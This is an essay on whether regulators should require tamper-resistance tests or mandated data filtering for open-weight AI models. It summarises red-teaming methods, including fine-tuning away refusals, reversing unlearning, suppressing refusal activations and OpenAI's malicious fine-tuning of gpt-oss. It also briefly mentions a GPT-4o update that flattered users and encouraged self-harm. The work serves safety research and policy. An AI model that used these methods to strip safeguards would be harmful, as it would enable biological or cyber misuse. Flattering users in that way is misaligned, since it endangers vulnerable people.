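# Performance Tests and Mandated Techniques as Rules for Open-Weight Model Safeguards

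## Open-weight safeguards and the two kinds of rule

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Well-known examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Researchers can study the internals of such a model, and organisations with sensitive data can run it on their own machines. But because anyone can modify the model, any safeguard against misuse has to survive changes to the model itself. A government that wants to require such safeguards can write the rule in two ways. A performance test requires a measured result, namely that the safeguard withstands specified attacks, and lets the developer choose how to build it. A mandated technique requires the developer to carry out a named practice, such as removing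 hazardous text from the training data, whatever the result.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation to produce a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and gpt-oss-120b has close to 120 billion. Training starts them at random values and adjusts them gradually until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The weights hold everything the model has learned, from French grammar to organic chemistry to a tendency to decline certain requests, so a person with the file of weights and suitable hardware has the whole model.

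Developers cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the weights, but existing copies would still work and their owners could share them.

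Publication also removes most of the protection around a hosted model. A company that hosts a model can filter users' prompts and the model's answers, watch for patterns of abuse, and close the accounts of people who break its terms. These protections run as separate software on the company's machines, so a user who runs the model alone can leave them out. Developers can ship filters alongside the weights, which helps well-meaning users, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable.

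Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept the same point from the developers' side in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Identity checks, content restrictions and oversight of deployment all depend on the developer controlling users' access to the model. A staged release delays the loss of that control. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3, then widened access, and finally published the full weights, after which only the safeguards inside the weights still applied.

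These losses matter more because open-weight models are capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model of the time on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk.

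### Attacks on the weights, and three safeguards against them

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs) so that its safeguards weaken. The most common form is a fine-tuning attack, which uses ordinary training to weaken the safeguard. The attacker first collects example texts. These are harmful requests paired with helpful answers if the aim is to end refusals, or technical documents if the aim is to restore or teach hazardous knowledge. In each training step, a program takes a small batch of these texts, measures how far the model's predictions differ from them, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. An attack may run for ten steps or ten thousand. Attackers can also delete some of the weights, merge two models or steer the activations directly, though researchers have studied these methods less.

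Hosted models are also vulnerable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers demonstrated the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through its provider's fine-tuning service, and concludes that restricting the distribution of weights does not fix the deeper weakness. The observation is correct, but a host, unlike a publisher of weights, can still inspect the data that customers submit and withdraw access from those who abuse it.

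Three kinds of safeguard can be built into the weights. One is refusal training, which trains a finished model on many harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. The model keeps the knowledge it would need to give a helpful answer, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal behavior, and training on a small number of harmful examples can do that. Tse and colleagues add that the attacker doesn't need to gather the examples, because the model will write them if prompted the right way.

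Unlearning is meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a chosen subject. The developer trains the model further so that it performs badly on that subject, for instance by scrambling its activations whenever the subject comes up, while keeping its performance on everything else as steady as possible. So far this has tended to hide knowledge rather than erase it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods.

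In data filtering, the developer screens documents before training, usually with keyword lists or an automatic classifier, and removes those on hazardous subjects so that the model never learns the material. An attacker then has no existing knowledge to reactivate and must teach the model the subject. Data filtering has been the most durable of the three safeguards in experiments so far, though one attempt at it did little for gpt-oss, and a filtered model can still use a hazardous paper that the user gives it.

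None of these safeguards is permanent. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make removing them laborious. They are not sure that even this is possible, since an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The largest models are harder to attack because they need expensive hardware and skilled staff, but one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered copy for everyone else to download.

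### Means and ends, narrow and broad

Other fields have long argued over whether to regulate results or practices, often using muddled terms. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts rules along two axes. He served on a US National Academies committee that built its 2018 report on high-hazard industries around these axes, and the chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* explains them. The first axis is whether a rule requires a means or an end: it can require a particular action, or it can require a result and leave the action open. The second is whether the rule is narrow, addressing one link in the chain of causes that leads to harm, or broad, addressing the harm itself. Together, the axes give four types of rule, shown here with an everyday example of each.

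| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow target | Prescriptive: install a particular type of valve | Performance-based: show that everyone can leave the building within a set time |
| Broad target | Management-based: write a safety plan, carry it out and revise it at regular intervals | General duty: keep the workplace free of recognised hazards |

Regulators do not always use these labels consistently. Some use "performance-based" for a duty to write and follow a safety plan, even though that duty requires an action and does not set a result to achieve.

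A prescriptive rule for open-weight models might read: *Before training, the developer must screen all training documents for hazardous biology, remove every flagged document, and record the method and the amount removed.* A performance-based rule might read: *Before publishing the weights, the developer must show that, after an outside team has fine-tuned the model on hazardous biology texts for up to 5,000 steps, it answers no more questions correctly on a fixed virology test than a model that never studied the subject.* The 5,000 figure is a placeholder. Both rules are narrow because they concern only what a downloader can get out of the model, and an attack on the public would require many other steps after release.

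Rules can also be broad. A management-based rule would require the developer to assess how people could misuse a modified model, then write and follow a plan to reduce that risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes roughly this approach. A general duty would forbid the release of any model that substantially helps someone cause mass casualties, and would penalise the developer if a model did so. According to the National Academies chapter, such a duty probably cannot be the only control where the harm may be catastrophic, because the penalty comes after the casualties.

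*Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) adopts a division from Hemenway (1980) that splits a performance rule into three parts: a requirement, which is the quality wanted; a criterion, which is the number that counts as enough; and a test, which is the method of finding out. In the sample rule, the requirement is that tampering should not yield a model with dangerous knowledge of biology. The criterion is the score of the model that lacks this knowledge. The test combines a set of virology questions with an attack budget, which is the steps, data, compute and skill the rule allows the attacker. The questions are a proxy benchmark, meaning harmless questions that stand in for a capability nobody can safely test directly. A regulator can get any one of the three parts wrong even when the other two are sound.

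A developer can comply with one of the sample rules and break the other. Suppose a developer filters its data exactly as prescribed, but the filter misses a good deal and the model still knows a lot of virology. The developer has followed the prescriptive rule, but its model fails the test. A second developer that filters nothing but invents a form of unlearning that holds for all 5,000 steps would pass the test while breaking the prescriptive rule. The rules also apply at different times. Filtering has to happen before training, whereas a test of the finished model comes after a long and expensive training run, which a developer who fails may have to repeat.

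### Where the line blurs

Car regulation is the textbook example of the two kinds of rule. In *Guidelines to Standardize Measures of Costs and Benefits*, Lew (2000), then director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gave federal agencies the tailpipe limit in grams per mile as an example of a performance standard. A prescriptive rule would instead require carmakers to fit a specific type of catalytic converter. Many rules fall between the two. A US court remarked in 1988 that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from a rule requiring lights. Montgomery and colleagues reply that infrared equipment might one day do the job more cheaply, which is a fair point, though carmakers in 1988 had few practical alternatives to lights.

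*The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, by Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, quotes OMB's view that the term "performance standard" is misleading where there is "only one feasible way to meet it". Such a rule effectively prescribes a technique.

An attack budget can easily turn a performance test into a mandate for a particular technique, even if the regulator who sets it doesn't intend that. Casper and colleagues report that refusal training and unlearning have consistently failed within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, while some filtered models have withstood thousands. A very small budget would allow all three safeguards. On present evidence, only filtering could meet a budget of a few thousand steps, so the rule would in effect require filtering without naming it. If the budget were high enough, no known method would pass, and the rule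 would either force developers to invent one or act as a ban on release.

The test may not remain a disguised mandate, however. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a presentation of the National Academies report, says the two kinds of rule offer equal flexibility when only one method works "at the present time". If someone devised an unlearning method that withstood thousands of steps, developers could use it at once under the test, but would have to wait for an amendment under a filtering mandate. The opposite case, in which attackers find a cheap way around filtering, matters at least as much. Once the testers adopt the new attack, filtered models begin to fail the test but still comply with the mandate.

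Prescriptions also drift towards tests. Regulators sometimes soften a mandate with an equivalence clause, which lets a firm use another method that works as well as the named one. Somebody then has to decide what "as well" means, which requires the measurement the regulator had avoided writing down. Tests can likewise accumulate detailed instructions. The US Environmental Protection Agency let engine makers choose how to reduce nitrogen oxides, then spent decades adding requirements on how to measure them, until manufacturers employed teams of engineers to follow the testing rules. A rule for open-weight models would come under the same pressure to specify the measurement, because the result of a fine-tuning attack depends on the training algorithm, the size of each adjustment, the number of steps and the content of the data. Still, the freedom at issue here is the choice of safeguard, and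 developers keep it even when a rule dictates the measurement in detail.

### What the choice turns on

US policy has favoured performance standards since at least 1993, when an executive order told agencies to specify objectives rather than behaviour wherever feasible. But Bennear and Coglianese knew of no systematic study that compared the costs and benefits of uniform performance standards and prescribed means on the same problem, and Coglianese still reported a shortage of such evidence in 2019. He thinks people rely too much on generic lists of advantages, and that regulators should instead consider the particular problem, the industry and their own capacity to enforce the rules.

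For open-weight models, that means deciding first what to measure. A model may refuse a request despite having the knowledge to answer it, or attempt an answer without having the knowledge, so a test of refusals and a test of recovered capability can pass different models. When checking compliance, regulators usually find actions easier to verify than results, since an inspector can see whether the valve is there. This may not carry over to training data that runs to trillions of words and word fragments, especially as developers' published documentation often omits how much they filtered. Testing is not routine either. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

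Developers will adapt to whatever the rule rewards. They may train for the test if the rule sets a performance test. If it mandates a technique, the easiest way to comply is to run a filter that produces a log and removes very little. Some methods that look sound when a regulator approves them will also fail later. Regulators need a way to drop a failed method from the rule quickly, because nobody can recall published weights and an amendment affects only models that haven't been released yet.

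## The case for requiring a measured result

The main concern of people who worry about open-weight models is what someone could do with an altered copy, and a performance test comes closer to measuring that than anything else a regulator could ask for. Testers attack the model a developer wants to publish, as a hostile downloader would, and see how much dangerous help they can get from it. On this view, a filtering log or a record of safety training matters only as far as it predicts the result of such an attack, so the regulator may as well ask for the test result itself.

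Developers have mostly measured how often their models refuse unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that the refusal rates published with recent open-weight releases describe only the version the developer released. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a shared set of tampering tests, makes the same criticism. Those rates don't show how a model will behave after an attacker trains the refusals away.

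Supporters can also point out that the science is unsettled. Researchers have tried to make safeguards last by deleting weights, adding noise to activations and training models against simulated attackers, but Casper and colleagues note that nobody has yet compared all these approaches thoroughly. A regulator who required one of them today would be guessing. If the rule set only the result, developers would have to make that guess, but they know more about their own models and could not release one that failed the test.

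The best-supported argument for requiring a measured result is that a test catches practices that a developer carries out faithfully but that don't work. OpenAI's gpt-oss release appears to contain an example.

### The rule written out

Let M be the model the developer wants to publish. An attack, *a*, is any procedure that turns M into a modified model, *a*(M). The rule is then:

max *h*(*a*(M)) < τ, over every attack *a* within budget B for which *u*(*a*(M)) ≥ *u*₀

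In words, the most dangerous model that anyone can make from M within the budget, while keeping it useful, must score below the threshold.

The function *h* is the hazardous-capability score, usually the share of questions the model gets right on a proxy benchmark, though which score to use is disputed. The threshold τ is the score at which the regulator would refuse release, and B is the attack budget. An attacker who does nothing stays within any budget, so the rule also covers the unmodified model. It covers attacks that involve no training too, and the test should include them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes experiments on three small open-weight models, two of which had safeguards meant to make them safer under fine-tuning. Harmful answers rose substantially when the experimenters wrote a malicious system prompt and supplied the opening words of the model's reply, or when they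 suppressed the internal activations associated with refusing.

The function *u* measures general usefulness, and *u*₀ is the minimum a model must reach for its result to count. Without this condition, a tester could train a model so narrowly on the benchmark's question format that it scored well but could do nothing else, and the developer would fail the test because of a model that helps nobody. But *u*₀ should not be high, because a model that has lost unrelated abilities, such as French, can still help an attacker with virology.

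The hardest part of the rule to verify is the word "every", because testers can try only some of the attacks the budget allows. One successful attack is enough to fail a model, but testers can't prove that it passes, however many unsuccessful attacks they run. The highest score they find is a lower bound on the true maximum.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 45 out of 100, the minimum usefulness is 70, and the budget is 5,000 training steps and $10,000.

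| Attack | Cost | Usefulness | Hazard score | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 82 | 12 | Yes |
| Train away refusals, 100 steps | $50 | 81 | 38 | Yes |
| Train on virology papers, 5,000 steps | $4,000 | 76 | 43 | Yes |
| Drill the benchmark's question format, 5,000 steps | $4,000 | 31 | 52 | No, the model is useless |
| Train on virology papers, 40,000 steps | $32,000 | 78 | 58 | No, over budget |

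The highest score that counts is 43, so the model passes. Suppose a second tester takes the same model, first trains away the refusals, and then uses the remaining 4,900 steps on virology papers. The model now scores 47 with its usefulness at 75, so it fails.

A regulator can set τ in two ways. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of danger, such as the score of a trained virologist. A relative threshold is the score of the best open-weight model already available, perhaps plus a small margin. The reasoning is that a release adds little risk if attackers can already download something equally dangerous. A relative threshold is easier to justify to a developer, but it can rise over time. If each release may exceed the last by two points, ten releases can raise the level by twenty without any of them breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider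 absolute risk as well.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They call this method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure, access to specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

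The team relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many answers, a program scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well. The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks such as a graduate-level science exam. The second stage trained it in one domain at a time. For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser and gave it public and in-house question sets. It also practised finding errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden string.

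The team compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level in its internal risk policy at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. So a tampered gpt-oss that scored below o3 would probably be below High too.

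On the four main biology tests, fine-tuning changed some results a great deal and left others short of expert level.

| Test | Expert baseline | gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; the released version scored 0 because it refused |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% (experts' consensus) | Below the consensus, one point above o3 |
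| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding errors in 52 unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3, above the other open-weight models |

The first row best illustrates why supporters want tampering tests, because anyone who tested only the released model would have recorded a zero.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, collaborated on four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was usually the most capable open-weight model in biology, but often only by a little. The team had not maliciously fine-tuned the other open-weight models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and, if anything, overstated the risk that gpt-oss added.

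The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated attacks on a computer network, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that the training had no refusals to remove, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, and that the model failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management.

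OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used the results. OpenAI first applied an absolute threshold, asking whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the testing had not raised the model to that level in either domain. OpenAI then applied a relative threshold, asking whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It answered no, because on most tests at least one existing model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release, though the company also weighed other evidence.

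A company can run this exercise without publishing its threshold, but a regulator that used it as a model for a legal rule would have to publish the number. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method beforehand and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI did not fully adopt the recommendation to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. In terms of the formula, the public received a description of B and many values of *h*, but not the value of τ.

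The comparison is also out of date, because a developer who asked OpenAI's relative question today would be comparing its model with far more capable ones than those of August 2025. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.

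### A filter that changed little

OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues checked whether this had made the model worse at biology. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had similar scores on general tests but whose biology data the company had not cut in the same way. They trained both models on the same data to stop them refusing requests. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, whereas it should have fallen behind if the reduction had worked.

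Supporters of performance tests have good reason to cite this. OpenAI's work could have satisfied a rule that required developers to filter hazardous biology from the training data and document the work, depending on the rule's wording. An inspector would have found real filters and a real reduction, but it took a measurement to show that the effect was small.

The finding is limited, however, because the researchers compared two different models rather than two copies of one model trained with and without the biology data. Other differences between the models could have hidden an effect. The dataset was also only halved, and a developer that removed nearly everything on the subject might get a different result. Casper and colleagues conclude from this and other studies that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how the developer does it. This is a problem for a mandate that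 requires filtering without specifying how, though a more exact mandate might avoid it.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on additional biology texts, since the missing texts seem to have mattered so little. They also list as a limitation that they did not try restoring the filtered documents, which could have raised the scores further. The second remark makes the first less reassuring, and only another experiment would settle which is right.

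### Who reports such tests

Few developers have followed OpenAI. Casper and colleagues reviewed the published documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, one from each developer. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for gpt-oss. The researchers caution that developers may have run tests without writing about them.

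Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss stood alone among frontier open-weight models, and they kept the statement unchanged in their August 2026 version. By then there was at least one other candidate, Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that the American AI company Thinking Machines had released in July. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions tests of variants with their refusals suppressed, and *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, also by Thinking Machines, gives more detail. The company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, ran them on its tests of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capability, and found that they gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered. This finding contributed to its decision to release. One reason not to count Inkling is that the company does not place it among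 the most capable frontier models.

Inkling's test, as described, was also milder than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines removed the refusals but does not describe further training in biology or hacking, which was the more expensive part of OpenAI's attack. It published no scores or threshold for the fine-tuned variants, so outsiders can't tell how close the models came to a worrying result.

It is unclear whether the larger releases later in 2026 add to the count. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model in October, and the same uncertainty applies to Mistral Large 4, Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3 series. The card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a smaller Meta model, lists refusal training and a rating for chemical and biological risk, but a published rating doesn't resolve the uncertainty because a developer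 can get one by testing the model exactly as released.

### Who asks for them, and who would make them law

Many researchers call for tampering tests. Casper and colleagues call them necessary for assessing the real-world risks of open models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing models before release with attacks on prompts, internal activations and weights. Thinking Machines treats safety testing as a necessary part of its own release process, and that testing includes what happens once someone removes the guardrails. Wallace and colleagues offer their method as guidance to other developers.

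None of these works proposes a law. Casper and colleagues explicitly leave governance outside the scope of their paper. Hedlin comes closer to a public rule. He wants the US government to set objective criteria for performance and safety and promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet them, paying only on delivery. He doesn't specify a tampering test, but one could be among the criteria. A developer whose model failed it would lose the payment but could still publish the model.

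One can consistently think that developers should run these tests and that a government should not yet require them. Casper and colleagues report that there is no standard procedure, and that nobody knows in general which attacks a test must include and which are redundant. To require the tests by law, a government would need both questions settled well enough to block a release and defend the decision in court. It would also have to deal with doubts about whether a passing result can be trusted. But Casper and colleagues also observe that private developers currently have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open-weight models. The thin record of voluntary testing fits that observation and is the best reason to think that recommendations alone will not be enough.

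### The cost to small developers

A legal requirement would also cost money, and critics can fairly say the burden would fall hardest on small companies and university groups. The gpt-oss figures support this. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train the larger model and roughly a tenth of that for the smaller one. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million and a little over $400,000. A tester who spent as much as the attacker in OpenAI's scenario, at least $1 million, would spend more than twice what it cost to train the smaller model. Testing also takes expertise. OpenAI used its own reinforcement-learning software and recruited 12 biologists with doctorates to set the human baseline for one of its tests. Casper and colleagues add that trying every variation of an attack would be prohibitively expensive for anyone.

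A regulator need not demand a million-dollar attack on every model, because some of the testing tools are free. *TamperBench* packages several kinds of fine-tuning attack together with attacks on a model's internal activations. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* offers open-source software that removes refusals in two ways, then measures the model's knowledge, its willingness to comply with harmful requests and the general quality of its writing. A small team could use such tools to run a basic test without inventing one, though Casper and colleagues warn that no existing framework covers the full range of attacks. One test can also serve for several models. OpenAI ran its malicious fine-tuning only on the larger gpt-oss model because it sensibly assumed that the smaller one was less capable.

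The rule also limits the cost of testing, because a single successful attack is enough to fail a model. Testers can start with the cheapest attacks and stop as soon as one works, so rejecting a weak safeguard costs little. A long, expensive search is worthwhile only when a model survives the cheap attacks and would be seriously dangerous if a stronger one succeeded. A regulator could therefore screen models by general capability first and exempt those too weak to approach the threshold under any affordable attack.

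That would relieve most small developers, whose models are usually modest, but one with a very capable model would still have to pay for the full test unless a government laboratory or some other funder covered it. In that case the objection is a much weaker argument for an exemption, since a downloader can do the same harm with the model whatever the size of the company that trained it.

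## The case for requiring data filtering

A test of the finished model gives its result only after training, when problems are hardest to fix. If the filter missed a lot of hazardous text, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch, as Casper and colleagues point out. In the best-documented experiment, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. At that rate, filtering the data for gpt-oss-120b would have cost at most about $42,000, compared with an estimated $4.2 million to retrain the model.

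A developer who expects a test already has a reason to filter early, so a careful developer may not need the mandate. The mandate matters more for a developer who is careless or who trusts a filter that works poorly. If that developer's finished model failed the test, the regulator would have to tell the developer to scrap it, and would probably come under heavy pressure not to.

When a rule names a practice, developers also know from the start what they have to do. Without a standard procedure for tampering tests, a small company can't easily predict whether it will pass one. A requirement to remove hazardous biology from the training data also leaves questions open, mainly about what counts as hazardous. A regulator could settle many of them by publishing a keyword list or a classifier for every developer to run, though it would still have to check that they ran it.

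The case for a mandate depends on filtering being effective. Supporters mainly argue that an attacker can restore suppressed knowledge more easily than teach a model something it never learned.

### How Deep Ignorance tested filtering

The best evidence for this comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., August 2025), a study from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several language models from scratch that differed only in how their training data was filtered. This design largely avoids the weakness of OpenAI's comparison between gpt-oss and a different model.

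The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects close to biological weapons, and a program searched every training document for those terms. Nearly 92% of the documents passed this search and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier that had learned from about 198,000 labelled documents judged whether each remaining document dealt with hazardous biology or merely shared some of its vocabulary. Because the keyword search had already cleared most documents, the classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as the training itself.

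The researchers compared an unfiltered model with two filtered versions. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. The first 500 billion were general text, and the last 50 billion contained more instructional and specialist material.

| Model | Documents removed, first 500 billion tokens | Documents removed, last 50 billion tokens |
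|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Strong filter (keywords only throughout) | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak filter (keywords, with the classifier added for the last stage) | 8.42% | 4.96% |

In the last stage, the strong filter removed nearly twice as much as the weak one, so the classifier would have kept almost half of what the keyword search removed. A rule that relied on keywords alone would make developers discard a good deal of harmless biology text. Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

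The team measured hazardous knowledge with public multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because a model can get those right without knowing the subject. In a harder version, models had to rate each possible answer separately instead of comparing the options, and the filtered models scored at about chance.

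### Absent and suppressed knowledge under attack

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations and was among the most tamper-resistant at the time. They also tested circuit breaking combined with adversarial training, which trains the model to withhold the knowledge even when its activations are disturbed. Before any fine-tuning, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the harder version.

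The attackers fine-tuned each model on the hazard-related documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the models with circuit breaking.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles instead. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. I think this is the study's strongest evidence for filtering, because general encyclopaedia articles could hardly have taught the models specialist virology. The knowledge must have survived the circuit breaking, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents could accidentally remove such a safeguard.

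Filtering failed a different test, in which the team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each question with the abstract that contained the answer. Models trained on filtered data answered well because they could still read and use a passage they had never seen. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer, so the team combined the two defences.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
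|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hazard-related biology | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner | About as good as filtering, perhaps slightly better |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, then answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the second weakness may matter little, because someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less convincing for a capable model that can search dozens of papers and work out a procedure from them, which a 6.9-billion-parameter model from 2025 could not do.

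The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data, hoping that a model trained on false information would be harder to correct than one that simply lacked the information. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. A regulator who requires more than filtering could therefore weaken the safeguard, even if the addition seems plausible.

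### What 10,000 steps cost an attacker

The team stopped its attack after 10,000 steps, and a longer or better attack might have done more. Running those steps is also cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. The four original fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two chips.

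O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is no great obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. They think finding good training material may be the attacker's main difficulty. The hazard-related documents and questions they used came from an earlier project that cost more than $200,000 and deliberately stuck to fairly harmless subjects. Assembling a collection of truly dangerous documents might take more expertise. But nobody has established how good such a collection needs to be, and the estimate of under $100 applies only to an attacker who already has one.

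The value of a filtering mandate depends heavily on who can get the filtered-out data. An attacker can download material from a public database and start training, but has to repeat much of the work of assembling material that is scattered, restricted or hard to recognise. Help from other AI systems may lower the remaining barriers. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, lists removing safeguards from open-weight biological models among the tasks that language models can assist with.

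### Larger models and finer filters

*Deep Ignorance* tested only one size of model, far smaller than today's leading open-weight releases. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering worked better as models grew, which would make a mandate easier to defend. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models this small could not learn those subjects well enough to test.

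They expressed the effect of the filter as lost computing. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computing *C* predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount, *C*′. The slowdown is then:

slowdown = *C* / *C*′

For the largest model, removing whole documents from the training data gave a slowdown of about 30, meaning that the filtered model learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered one trained with one-thirtieth of the computing. Removing only the medical tokens within documents gave a slowdown of more than 7,000. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both methods had more effect on larger models.

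Token filtering works better than document filtering because hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in those documents. To catch every such phrase, a document filter has to discard a lot of useful English too. Token filtering keeps the surrounding text and either hides the flagged tokens from the model or stops it from learning to predict them.

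A mandate would have to allow for this. Early evidence might have suggested a rule that developers remove every flagged *document*, which would have required the weaker method. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested another improvement by filtering medical text out of the training data and also interrupting training at intervals with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to reach an unfiltered model's performance as after filtering alone. The added steps change the model rather than the documents, so a developer would get no credit for them under a rule that defined the practice as filtering.

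These results are encouraging, but a frontier model may have hundreds of times as many parameters. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need increasingly thorough filtering. The researchers behind these results also used public research data and could define the unwanted subject themselves. OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss had much less apparent effect, so a company's filter may not match a laboratory's.

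### Which harms filtering can reduce

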